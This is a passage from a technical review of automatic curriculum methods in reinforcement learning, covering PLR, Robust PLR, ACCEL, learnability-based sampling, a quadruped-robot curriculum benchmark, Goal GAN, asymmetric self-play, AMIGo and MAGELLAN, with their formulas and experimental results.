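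PAIRED also depends on how the teacher builds its levels. Dennis and colleagues tried having the teacher choose what to put on each of the 169 tiles in order. The mazes the learner could solve then had an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the usual method. They suspect that an untrained teacher working tile by tile produces mostly impossible mazes. Regret is correctly zero for each of these, but a teacher that gets only zeros can't learn what a good maze looks like.

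In the second experiment, the teacher applied twisting forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every time step. To help worst-case training, the researchers limited these forces to a tenth of the robot's own strength at first and raised the limit to full strength over 300 iterations. After that, the worst-case teacher made the task impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. PAIRED's teacher kept the task feasible because its reward depended on the antagonist's success. In tests with altered mass and friction, the PAIRED robot performed better. The experiment didn't include random forces, so again it shows an advantage only over worst-case training.

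### Prioritised Level Replay: choosing without building

*Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) introduces PLR, a method that chooses levels without training a teacher network. It needs only a generator that can reproduce a level from an identifier such as a random seed. At the start of each episode, PLR either draws a new level or returns to an old one, favouring those on which the learner's predictions have been poor.

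Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a value function V(s) alongside the policy, which predicts the return still to come from state s. The error in one step of prediction is

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

where r_t is the reward at that step. PLR combines these errors into a score for the level:

score = (1/T) Σ_t | Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k |

Here λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later errors get. Jiang and colleagues argue that the score should be highest for levels at the edge of the learner's ability. When the learner always succeeds or always fails, the value function comes to predict the outcome and the errors shrink. When the learner only sometimes succeeds, the errors stay large because the outcome keeps differing from the prediction.

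A score becomes outdated as the learner changes, so PLR also favours levels it hasn't used for a while. The probability of replaying level i is

P_i = (1 − ρ) × (1/rank_i)^{1/β} / Σ_j (1/rank_j)^{1/β} + ρ × (c − C_i) / Σ_j (c − C_j)

where rank 1 is the highest score, c is the number of episodes so far and C_i is the episode in which the level last appeared. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, the researchers set both ρ and β to 0.1. The second-ranked level then has (1/2)^10, or about a thousandth, of the top level's weight in the first term. Almost every score-based choice goes to whichever level currently ranks first, and variety comes from updating the scores and from the second term. The method produced gains only when both terms were active.

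After training on 200 levels per game, PLR's learners scored 28% higher on unseen levels than learners trained on uniformly sampled levels, with significant gains in 10 of the 16 games. Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning, which follows the slope of recent returns, improved on uniform sampling by 3%. In one family of grid mazes, PLR with 6,000 training levels outperformed uniform sampling from all of the roughly four billion possible levels. On the harder mazes, PLR needed about 4,000 updates to find a useful curriculum.

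### Why the robust version trains on less

PLR came with no guarantee like PAIRED's. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues supplied one by describing PLR as a game with two teachers, one that draws random levels and one that replays levels with high regret. If a fraction p of the training levels comes from the second teacher and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, then at equilibrium the learner's worst-case regret is at most

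2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p)

above the lowest achievable. With returns between 0 and 1 and an even split between the teachers, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. The researchers also built an example to show that the problem is real. With the same numbers, the best achievable worst-case regret is 0.5, but the learner ends up with almost 0.75, because it adopts a policy that does well on random levels at the expense of a few important ones.

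The bound disappears when p = 1. Robust PLR therefore runs the learner on new random levels only to score them, and updates the policy only on replayed levels. At a replay rate of one half, this discards half of the experience that ordinary PLR would train on.

### Two stand-ins for regret

The guarantee also requires the replay teacher to rank levels by regret. PLR's original score doesn't measure regret, since it treats pleasant and unpleasant surprises alike. Jiang and colleagues use two replacements. Positive value loss keeps only the pleasant surprises:

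(1/T) Σ_t max( Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k , 0 )

When γ and λ are both 1, the inner sum is simply the return the learner got from step t onward minus the return it had predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, compares the prediction with the best return the learner has ever achieved on the level:

(1/T) Σ_t ( R_max − V(s_t) )

In the three-level example, suppose the value function predicts the learner's average return at every step, and the learner has reached the best possible return on each level at least once. MaxMC then gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0, which are the true regrets. Positive value loss is noisier. On the frontier level, it gives 0.6 after a successful attempt with a return of 0.8, but 0 after a failed one.

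If we add a fourth level that has a best possible return of 0.8 and that the learner has never solved, its true regret is 0.8, the highest of the four. But R_max and the prediction are both 0, and no attempt has beaten the prediction, so both stand-ins score the level 0, the same as the impossible one. They can find levels that the learner solves occasionally, but they can't distinguish an impossible level from a solvable one that the learner has never solved. PAIRED can, if its antagonist has solved the level. Later experiments also found that the usual stand-ins do not track true regret well.

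Robust PLR still outperformed PAIRED. With 25 blocks per maze and 250 million training steps, Robust PLR scored an average of 0.6 over eight test mazes, compared with 0.5 for ordinary PLR, 0.4 for domain randomisation, 0.2 for PAIRED and 0 for worst-case training. Its advantage over ordinary PLR was statistically significant when the two were compared after the same number of policy updates.

In a car-racing simulation, Jiang and colleagues tested the learners on copies of 20 Formula 1 circuits. Robust PLR clearly beat ordinary PLR with half as many updates. PAIRED's teacher found simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and its learner drove poorly even on easy tracks. When the researchers let PAIRED's teacher supply the levels for replay, the learner drove much better than under PAIRED alone but worse than one trained on random tracks.

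### ACCEL: mutating the levels that worked

PLR can replay only the levels its generator produces. In a large task space, a random draw rarely yields a level at the edge of a skilled learner's ability. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds mutation, as in POET. Its algorithm, ACCEL, trains the learner on a replayed level, makes a few random edits to that level, such as adding or removing a wall, and tests the learner on the result without updating its policy. The edited level enters the replay buffer if its positive value loss is high enough. The method assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only a little, so edited versions of a useful level are likely to be useful too.

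In the maze experiments, ACCEL started from empty rooms, and its mazes soon had more walls and longer solutions than those of the other methods. Learners trained with ACCEL then solved 53% of test mazes measuring 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than any in training. Learners trained with PLR solved 25%, while those trained with PAIRED, worst-case training or domain randomisation all failed. The successful learners roughly followed the left-hand rule, keeping a wall on one side until they reached the goal.

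On POET's walking course with all eight terrain settings varying, ACCEL reached nearly 75% of the best possible score, almost three times PLR's result. The edits and the simple starting levels both helped, and the simple start mattered more here than in the mazes. Walkers trained by the other methods may have learned to freeze, as walkers did in POET's control experiments.

The comparison with POET is less direct, because Parker-Holder and colleagues used its published courses and difficulty thresholds rather than rerunning it, which would have taken a lot of computation. ACCEL's buffer filled with "extremely challenging" courses without POET's novelty ranking or its 50-to-300 filter. ACCEL needed one graphics card and well under 1% of POET's training steps (the paper gives both 0.05% and 0.5%). But a course can enter the buffer before the learner has mastered it, so the buffer's contents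 don't show what the learner can solve. ACCEL's single policy solved 12% of newly drawn extremely challenging courses, against 1% for PLR.

ACCEL's walkers had low success rates on six courses rebuilt from POET's published results, though nine of ten runs solved at least one of the six at least once in 100 attempts. The test was harder than POET's because POET's walkers trained on one fixed version of each course, while ACCEL's faced a new version every time. ACCEL therefore produces courses of similar difficulty with far less compute and trains one walker that can handle many of them. POET's specialists may still solve individual courses that ACCEL's generalist can't.

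### Later changes to the mechanism

Much newer systems still use PLR's replay rule. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses it to choose among stored levels, and *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) combines it with randomly chosen episode lengths for new levels.

In a two-player game, a level's difficulty depends on the opponent, so the teacher in MAESTRO estimates regret for pairs of levels and opponents rather than for levels alone (Samvelyan, 2024, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*). MAESTRO keeps a population of opponents, each with its own buffer of high-regret levels. Choosing the level and the opponent separately, each by highest average regret, can miss the pair with the highest regret.

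A 2026 method called SHED drops regret altogether. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, give the teacher the learner's scores p_1 to p_m on a fixed set of evaluation levels. The teacher chooses a training level, the learner practises on it for a set number of steps, and the teacher's reward depends on the new scores p′_i:

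reward = Σ_i (p′_i − p_i) − η × cv

The term cv is the standard deviation of the changes divided by their average, so it penalises progress on some levels at the expense of others. η sets the strength of the penalty. Practice on an impossible level should bring little or no improvement, so the teacher does not need to estimate the best possible return.

With this reward, the teacher must wait for a whole period of training to find out whether one choice was good. SHED reduces the waiting by training a generative model to predict how the learner's scores will change, and by reusing the finished teacher for new learners. PAIRED's theorem doesn't apply to this reward. The penalty can also become erratic, because dividing by the average change gives a huge number whenever gains and losses nearly cancel out.

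## Do automatic curricula beat random or hand-made ones?

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, often on a few hand-drawn mazes or tracks. Simple alternatives sometimes did better than expected. Training on random mazes beat PAIRED in one comparison, and a hand-made rotation of obstacles beat POET on the hardest courses in another.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that the regret-based teachers chose many levels the learner had already mastered.

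### What the regret scores select

The researchers built a simulator called JaxNav, in which a wheeled robot with a laser rangefinder has to reach a goal on an 11-by-11-metre map without hitting a wall. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those that the best learner trained with PLR and MaxMC never solved to those it always solved. They compared the learner's success rate on each level with MaxMC and positive value loss, the two usual stand-ins for regret.

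On a solvable level, regret should fall as the learner succeeds more often, but MaxMC, one stand-in for regret, rose slightly. Positive value loss, the other stand-in, tended to be higher on levels the learner solved only sometimes, but it was so noisy that many mastered levels scored just as high. The paper's abstract states without qualification that the stand-ins correlate with success rate, which overstates these weak correlations. The researchers suspect the value function is the cause. The robot sees little of the map at once, so its predictions of future reward are poor, and both scores depend on those predictions.

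The contents of the replay buffers are stronger evidence. Averaged over training, learners had a success rate of about 85% on the levels in PLR's buffers and 94% to 97% on those in ACCEL's. The median level in every buffer had a success rate of at least 95%.

Rutherford and colleagues propose scoring levels by learnability instead:

learnability = p(1 − p)

where p is the learner's success rate on the level. A level solved half the time scores 0.25, the maximum. A level solved 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one that the learner always or never solves scores 0. We can read p as the chance that an attempt shows the learner how to succeed, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. The formula comes from earlier work by Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed for two simple kinds of learner that picking the level with the highest value gives the largest expected improvement at each step. It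 is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, or σ² in group relative policy optimisation. Levels in the PLR and ACCEL buffers had an average learnability of only 0.01 to 0.02.

### Sampling for Learnability

Their method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), measures p directly. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. Draw 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the current policy on each for 2,000 time steps without updating it, and record the success rate.
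3. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest learnability.
4. Train for 50 rounds on batches that are half from this buffer and half new random levels.
5. Rebuild the buffer and repeat.

On JaxNav, the researchers trained only on the top 100 levels, which had an average learnability of 0.22 and an average success rate of 59%.

Step 2's extra attempts add little time because JaxNav runs thousands of levels in parallel on a graphics card and the attempts don't update the policy. A full SFL run took 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ACCEL and 84 for Robust PLR. The researchers also reduced SFL's training on single-robot JaxNav so that it used no more computing time than ACCEL. With a slow simulator, the extra attempts could add far more time.

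The exact formula matters less than avoiding levels the learner always fails or always solves. When the researchers gave equal weight to every level with a success rate p strictly between 0 and 1, the learner did worse than with the learnability score, p(1 − p), but still beat PLR and ACCEL. Replacing MaxMC with learnability also improved PLR and ACCEL. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* also uses the learnability score to choose levels.

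SFL needs a clear success or failure on each level. For graded scores, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the returns, but they didn't test it. SFL also needs random generation to produce learnable levels reasonably often, which may not happen in a very large task space.

### Testing each learner on its own worst levels

Average scores on hand-drawn levels are a weak measure of robustness, which unsupervised environment design is meant to produce. Rutherford and colleagues therefore measured conditional value at risk (CVaR). They gave the learner ten attempts at each of 10,000 random solvable levels, reran it on the α% of levels where it did worst, and reported its average success rate on the rerun. The rerun is necessary because some levels land in the worst group through bad luck. The test still covers only levels that the generator can produce.

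| Domain | How SFL compared with the other methods |
|---|---|
| JaxNav, one robot | About equal on average over all levels, better on the worst ones |
| JaxNav, four robots | Better on both hand-designed and random maps, where PLR and ACCEL did no better than random levels |
| Minigrid mazes | About equal to most methods on hand-designed mazes, better on the worst random ones |
| XLand-Minigrid, grid worlds with varying rules and goals | Better than PLR and random tasks on average and on the worst tasks |

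A further control tested whether selecting by regret was itself the problem. The researchers kept SFL's procedure but scored levels by 1 − p, where p is the learner's success rate, and removed every impossible level. This comes close to selecting by true regret. On single-robot JaxNav, this oracle matched SFL. The same score did badly when impossible levels stayed in, because their success rate is zero and they therefore score highest. So selecting by regret works if the teacher can measure it, but the usual estimates of regret were too inaccurate for this domain.

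### Fourteen curricula on five robots

In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) ran fourteen curricula on simulated versions of five four-legged robots, including Boston Dynamics' Spot and Unitree's Go1. They ran each curriculum five times on each robot, for a total of 350 runs. They were not promoting a method of their own, and all learners on a given robot trained with PPO for the same number of steps.

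Eight numbers set the slopes, stairs, gaps, blocks and bumps of each level, and a difficulty setting scales the terrain from flat at 0 to full height at 1. The robot succeeds if it stays upright and ends far enough from where it started. Gilewicz and colleagues tested the learners on random levels at difficulties of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and on a held-out set of regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks. These four test sets and five robots gave 20 comparisons. In each, the "top group" was the best method plus every method not significantly worse.

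No method reached the top group every time. A terrain curriculum from standard robotics practice reached it 13 times and ACCEL 11 times. Robust PLR and domain randomisation on uniformly drawn levels never reached it. PAIRED reached it once, although it simulates twice as many steps because it has a second learner.

The terrain curriculum is hand-designed, but it also adapts. Each group of 32 simulated robots gets one random terrain, which starts at a difficulty of 0.5 or less. The difficulty rises by 0.1 when at least half the group succeeds, and falls when the robots cover less than half the commanded distance. The curriculum's success is therefore evidence for a simple adaptive rule rather than a fixed schedule of difficulty.

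The count of top groups is a rough measure. The researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons, and an erratic method can stay in a top group because five runs are too few to show that it is worse. On the robot W01-TEK, a PAIRED variant that averaged 70.3%, with a standard deviation of 26.4 points, made the top group on the easiest random levels, while a method that averaged 90.2% with very little variation missed it. The study is also a preprint that used only one learning algorithm and one training budget per robot, and scores on two robots were still rising when training stopped.

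Domain randomisation's poor results are partly due to the generator. Gilewicz and colleagues chose the terrain ranges to suit one robot, W01-TEK. At a difficulty of 0.25, learners trained on uniform levels solved 84.5% of that robot's test levels, against 91.2% for the best method. The same ranges were much too hard for the other robots. At full difficulty, no method solved more than 19.1% of levels on Go1 or 5% on the remaining three.

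### Easy levels or adaptation?

Two controls in the benchmark use random levels chosen without regard to the learner's progress. One keeps the difficulty at 0.1 throughout training, and the other draws a new difficulty between 0 and 1 for each level. The table gives success rates for two of the robots on random test levels with a difficulty of 0.25.

| Training levels | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
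|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, easy | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Random, mixed difficulty | 61.2% | 42.5% | 36.4% | 34.2% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| PLR with learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |

On random test levels, nearly all of the terrain curriculum's advantage comes from training on easy levels. Switching from the full range of levels to easy ones added 26.7 points on the Go1 robot, and the terrain curriculum added only 0.7 more. On Google's Barkour robot, the switch added 38.6 points and the curriculum another 0.6.

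Training on easy levels helped even when the test levels were hard. When Gilewicz and colleagues tested Go1 at full difficulty, learners trained only on easy levels solved 13.2% of the test levels, while those trained on full-difficulty levels solved 3.9%. Training on the full range probably wastes much time on terrain that the robot can't yet cross.

Easy levels explain less of the gain on held-out terrain. They added 8.4 points on Go1 and 6.0 on Barkour, and the terrain curriculum added a further 7.2 and 14.5. The terrain curriculum also trains the robot on harder ground, so mixed difficulty is a fairer baseline. Against that baseline, the curriculum's lead shrinks to 3.3 points on Go1 and 8.6 on Barkour, and to less than half a point on the other three robots. ACCEL beat mixed difficulty on held-out terrain by 2.6 to 6.0 points on four robots and trailed by one point on W01-TEK. These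 are differences between averages of five runs, so the smaller ones could be noise.

Robust PLR gives a cleaner test of selection because it draws from the same generator as full-range randomisation. On random test levels, it gained 11.0 points on Go1 and 12.6 on Barkour, both statistically significant, but it did not improve results on the other three robots. Making the random levels easier gained more than twice as much on Go1 and Barkour.

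A much smaller experiment suggests that ordering levels by difficulty isn't enough. Liu and David (2026), in *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments*, trained a simulated fire engine to cross a burning forest on an eight-by-eight grid. An evolutionary search produced six maps of increasing difficulty, ending with the one used for testing. After 50,000 steps on each map, the learner succeeded every time. Across 30 random sequences of six maps, the average success rate was 47%, and sorting those sequences from easy to hard gave 43%. With twice as much training, both the random and the sorted sequences averaged 63%.

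The generated sequence was automatic but did not adapt to the learner. Its advantage may come from having suitable intermediate maps, since a sequence with only the two hardest maps failed completely. One map proved very hard to learn even though the difficulty measure, which counted how many direct routes the fire blocked, rated it as moderate. Liu and David tested their own method on a single target map, so this is weak evidence about larger problems.

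### How much the ranking depends on the learner and the test

*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers in Kinetix, a simulator that generates physics tasks from shapes, joints and thrusters. PLR earned higher returns than random levels after two billion steps. But in the most complex setting, PLR kept replaying levels that had a high positive value loss and that the learner rarely solved. In JaxNav, PLR's buffers instead held too many levels the learner had already mastered. In both cases, the score predicted learnability poorly.

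The researchers then kept the teachers the same and changed the learner. They capped the size of the network's weights and had the value function predict a distribution over possible returns instead of a single number. These changes improved the results for PLR, SFL, ACCEL and plain random levels. On the simplest levels, an ordinary learner's return under PLR fell as training continued from two to five billion steps, while the modified learner's kept rising. A plateau that looks like a failure of the curriculum may therefore come from the learner. This isn't an entirely outside check, because Michael Dennis, who led the work on PAIRED, is a co-author. It also covers only one simulator and one learning algorithm.

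Adding variety to the training mixture doesn't guarantee an improvement either. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained language models that act on images, using a pool of 200 environments and a fixed amount of computation. Performance sometimes fell as the number of environment types increased, and a chosen subset of 30 did better than the full pool. A staged curriculum that gradually withdrew written hints and made the problems larger also did better than direct training. Zhu and colleagues were testing their own selection method and curriculum, but their results are consistent with the robot benchmark's finding that the contents of the random mixture matter a great deal.

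Which method does best can also depend on the test. For three of the five robots, the method that did best on random levels at a difficulty of 0.25 did not do best on held-out terrain. In the Minigrid mazes, SFL's advantage on the worst levels disappeared when Rutherford and colleagues halved the number of walls.

The case for adaptive curricula is therefore strongest on unfamiliar terrain and on the levels a learner handles worst. When test levels resemble those in training, a random generator with a sensible range of difficulty can provide most of the benefit. But choosing that range takes knowledge of the learner, and an adaptive teacher can sometimes compensate for a poor choice.

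## How can one agent propose goals for another?

The teachers described so far mostly change the level, by moving walls or raising stumps. A teacher can also keep the level fixed and change the learner's goal, such as which corner of a maze to reach or how to arrange blocks on a table.

This requires goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which the policy receives a goal g as an extra input. An ordinary policy gives the probability of each action a in a state s, written π(a | s). A goal-conditioned policy is π(a | s, g), so one network can act differently in the same state depending on the goal. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a very simple reward:

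reward = 1 if distance(f(s), g) ≤ ε, otherwise 0

Here f picks out the part of the state that the goal refers to, such as the robot's position, and ε is the tolerance. The episode ends when the learner reaches the goal, so the expected return is the probability of reaching it in time.

It is often easy to check whether a robot has reached its goal but hard to measure its progress, especially in a maze. But a learner rewarded only for reaching a goal gets no information about how to reach it if it never succeeds, so the choice of practice goals matters a lot.

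### Goal GAN: goals the learner sometimes reaches

Florensa and colleagues train the learner on goals of intermediate difficulty, which they define as a success rate between 0.1 and 0.9. After each round of practice, their algorithm labels every goal by whether it fell in this range, then trains a generative adversarial network (GAN) on the labels. The GAN's discriminator learns to recognise suitable goals, and its generator learns to produce goals that the discriminator classifies as suitable. Two thirds of the next batch come from the generator and the rest from a store of old goals, so that the learner doesn't forget them.

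The band is imprecise in practice because the learner attempts most goals no more than four times per round. A goal therefore qualifies if the learner has both reached it and missed it at least once.

In the main experiments, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to reach any point in an open square or a U-shaped maze. Over ten runs, Goal GAN learned faster than uniform sampling, which spent many attempts on goals the ant couldn't yet reach. Adding a penalty for distance from the goal made things worse because the ant learned to stay still, like the walkers that froze in front of POET's stumps.

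Only about 20% of the training goals were of suitable difficulty at any time. Even so, Goal GAN performed nearly as well as an oracle that drew goals at random and kept only the suitable ones, which took orders of magnitude more attempts. A generator trained on every attempted goal, suitable or not, did worse, which suggests that matching goals to the learner's ability helped.

Goal GAN also outperformed uniform sampling when few goals were reachable. In a test with a six-dimensional goal space, the agent could reach only about 0.02% of the space.

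### Asymmetric self-play: the teacher does the task first

A generator can still propose an impossible goal. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by having the teacher carry out the task before the learner tries it. The teacher, called Alice, and the learner, called Bob, take turns controlling the same body. In the "repeat" version, the environment resets after the teacher stops, and the learner has to reach the state where the teacher finished. In the "reverse" version, the environment doesn't reset, and the learner has to undo what the teacher did.

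If the teacher takes t_A steps and the learner takes t_B, their rewards are:

learner's reward = −γ t_B

teacher's reward = γ max(0, t_B − t_A)

Here γ only sets the scale. The two agents share a limit of t_max steps, and if the learner fails, t_B is set to the remaining time, t_max − t_A. The table gives invented examples with γ = 1 and t_max = 80, the limit in the paper's maze experiments.

| Task | t_A | Learner's attempt | t_B | Teacher's reward |
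|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to a nearby tile | 4 | Succeeds | 4 | 0 |
| Turn on the light | 10 | Succeeds slowly | 18 | 8 |
| Open the door | 15 | Fails | 65 | 50 |
| Open the door and turn off the light | 30 | Fails | 50 | 20 |
| A long tour of the maze | 45 | Fails | 35 | 0 |

When the learner fails, the teacher's reward is t_max − 2t_A, or zero if that is negative. The teacher therefore gets the highest reward for the quickest task that the learner can't do. Once the learner can open the door in 16 steps, the reward for that task drops to 1, and the 30-step task has the highest reward. PAIRED favours short unsolved mazes for a similar reason.

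In the repeat version, the learner starts from the same state and with the same body as the teacher, so repeating the teacher's actions solves the task. In the reverse version, a solution is guaranteed only if actions can be undone. Sukhbaatar and colleagues used only the repeat version for Mountain Car, in which a car must build up momentum to escape a valley, because the reverse task of rolling back down is much easier than climbing out.

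They also argue that in a finite, deterministic world, the learner ends up taking the fastest route between any two states. If it were slow on some route, the teacher could earn a positive reward by demonstrating a faster one, so the pair would not yet be at equilibrium. The argument assumes policies stored as tables and either resets or perfect reversibility, and it doesn't carry over to neural networks that improve in small steps. The teacher also isn't rewarded for covering a wide range of tasks. In a simulation of a swimming worm, it mostly taught the learner to move in one direction.

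The experiments mixed self-play with practice on a target task. In a maze with a light switch, a key switch and a door, the teacher at first touched no objects, then one, then two, then three. The learner mastered the target task much sooner than learners trained on that task alone or with a random teacher. On Mountain Car, self-play performed about as well as two established exploration methods, VIME and SimHash. On the worm task, the self-play learner improved sooner than with either method but finished with a score similar to SimHash's. In StarCraft, where the learner had to build military units, self-play also beat a bonus for visiting rare states.

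These comparisons count only the episodes on the target task, not those used for self-play. That makes sense if target rewards are hard to obtain, but it leaves out much of the simulation. Florensa and colleagues found self-play slower than Goal GAN on the ant tasks even without counting the teacher's attempts, which would have roughly doubled the amount of simulation attributed to self-play.

The results also depended on the designer's choices. When the maze's light was initially off in only 30% of self-play episodes, the reverse version worked well but the repeat version did poorly. The target task required turning the light on, and with these settings the learner practised that mostly in the reverse version.

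### Robot manipulation: copying the teacher's solution

*Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation* (Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) applied the repeat version to a simulated robot arm at a table. The teacher moves objects around for a fixed number of steps, and the final arrangement becomes the goal. The learner starts from the original arrangement and must place every object within 4 centimetres and 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of its target.

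The teacher earns 5 points if the learner fails and 1 point for any valid goal, and loses 3 if an object ends up outside the working area. The number of steps no longer affects the reward. A time-based reward performed about the same in tests.

Their main addition was imitation. When the learner fails, the algorithm treats the teacher's attempt as a demonstration and trains the learner to make the same actions more likely:

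learner's loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.5 × imitation loss

The method skips imitation on goals that the learner has already solved, because the teacher may have reached them by a roundabout route. It also clips the imitation loss to discourage large policy changes in a single update.

The researchers tested the learner on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking tasks with one or two blocks. The self-play learner never trained directly on these tasks, whereas the baselines without self-play trained on a mixture of all four.

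| Training method | Result on the four tasks |
|---|---|
| Self-play with imitation | Solved all four |
| Self-play without imitation | Solved none |
| Direct training, no curriculum | Made no progress |
| Targets gradually moved further away, with stricter rotation | Learned only to push and flip a single block |
| Lifting and stacking gradually made more common | Learned none |
| Both hand-designed curricula together | Could not lift or stack |

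Plappert and colleagues say they spent a lot of time improving the hand-designed curricula. But those baselines had no demonstrations to copy, and self-play failed completely without demonstrations. The experiment therefore shows that goals with solutions worked far better than goals alone, but not that the teacher chose better goals than a designer would. Self-play supplies those solutions without human effort.

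The other ablations had smaller effects. Removing the clipping slowed learning slightly on lifting and stacking, and imitating the teacher on goals the learner had already solved made flipping unstable. Setting one goal per episode instead of up to five made learning much slower and less stable.

A larger run used up to ten varied objects and 256 graphics processors per policy, compared with one processor in the block experiments. The researchers then tested the learner on objects it had never seen, in tasks such as setting a table, placing chess pieces and solving a tangram. It transferred reasonably well to many of these tasks without further training, but struggled to trap rolling balls, assemble a rainbow from curved pieces and stack more than three blocks. Training and testing both took place in simulation. The training method needs a simulator because the learner must start from exactly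 the same state as the teacher.

### AMIGo: a rising threshold of effort

Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGo*, removed the need for resets by using a teacher that doesn't act in the world. Their teacher is a network that looks at a grid world and picks a tile. The learner must change what is on that tile, perhaps by moving there, picking up a key or opening a door. The teacher can now propose impossible goals, so its reward has to discourage them:

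- +0.7 if the learner reaches the goal in at least t* steps
- −0.3 if the learner reaches it sooner or never reaches it

The threshold t* rises by one after the learner reaches ten goals in a row that each take more than t* steps. If t* is 5, the teacher receives a reward of 0.7 for a goal that takes eight steps and a penalty of 0.3 for one that takes three. As t* rises, the teacher eventually stops being rewarded for goals that take eight steps.

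Campero and colleagues tested AMIGo on six tasks in MiniGrid, a set of grid worlds that change every episode. In the key-corridor tasks, the learner must find a key that unlocks the room containing a ball. The obstructed mazes can also require it to open chests and remove obstacles. The table gives the task reward at the end of training, averaged over five runs. The RND method rewards the learner for reaching unfamiliar states, and RIDE rewards it for actions with a large effect.

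| Task | AMIGo | RND | RIDE | Asymmetric self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key corridor, medium | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, medium | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, medium-hard | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Key corridor, hard | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Key corridor, harder | 0.44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstructed maze, hard | 0.17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The baselines had a fair chance, because the researchers tried RND and RIDE with four combinations of full and partial views, reported the best results, and checked that their self-play code worked on easier grids. But AMIGo was unreliable on the hard tasks. Its score of 0.17 on the last one comes from one successful run out of five.

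In addition to its basic reward, the teacher received a share of the reward when the learner solved the actual task, and a bonus for choosing tiles whose contents changed between episodes. Removing either one left AMIGo with no task reward on the four hardest tasks. Smoother versions of the effort reward also failed on those four, so the method depends heavily on the details of the teacher's reward.

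### Following progress instead of difficulty

Success rates and step counts measure how hard a goal is now, not how much the learner would gain from practising it. Suppose the goal is to get through a door that opens at random half the time, whatever the learner does. The success rate stays at 0.5, so Goal GAN would keep the goal and the learnability score p(1 − p) would be at its maximum, although there is nothing to learn.

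A learning-progress teacher looks at the change in success rate instead. If P_t(g) is the learner's probability of reaching goal g at time t, its learning progress over the next k episodes is

LP(g) = P_{t+k}(g) − P_t(g)

Nobody can measure future progress, so most methods estimate it from recent progress. Many use the absolute value of recent progress, so that the learner also returns to goals it is forgetting. Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning, for example, measures progress as the slope of the learning curve.

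Much of this work comes from developmental robotics, where researchers call it intrinsically motivated goal exploration. The robot sets itself a goal, attempts it, records the result and favours the kinds of goals on which its results are changing. Baranes and Oudeyer's SAGG-RIAC method divides the goal space into regions and tracks progress in each. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods have let physical robots learn skills like tool use in a few dozen hours.

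Florensa and colleagues found that SAGG-RIAC learned more slowly than Goal GAN in their ant experiments. They attribute this to how SAGG-RIAC divides the goal space, which increasingly favoured areas that already had many regions. When they chose goals by learning progress without this partition, the ant learned about as well as it did with goals of intermediate difficulty. But measuring progress took extra attempts, because the algorithm needed success rates from before and after each update.

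### Predicting progress on goals described in words

*Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions* (2022) extended AMIGo's teacher from proposing coordinates to proposing goals in language. Language can describe far more goals than coordinates can, but the learner's progress on them is harder to track. Testing the learner regularly on tens of thousands of goals is impractical. If the teacher updates its estimate of the learner's ability on a goal only when the learner practises that goal, it misses any improvement that carries over from similar goals. Experts can sort the goals into groups, but the teacher then relies on those groups being right.

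MAGELLAN uses a language model to predict the learner's chance of success from the goal's description. It trains on the outcomes of recent attempts and keeps older copies of its weights, so it can compare its current prediction C_now with an earlier one:

estimated progress = | C_now(g) − C_earlier(g) |

If the estimate for growing a particular plant rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the progress is 0.4. The model learns to represent similar goals in similar ways, so its estimates for other plants change too, even those the learner hasn't practised growing. MAGELLAN then samples goals in proportion to their estimated progress. It also picks a share of goals at random, which starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

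Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text-based world where the learner picks up objects, grows plants with water and feeds animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without water. Only 0.1%, or about 25 goals, involved growing a carnivore. The learner was a language model with 248 million parameters, trained for 500,000 episodes in each of eight runs.

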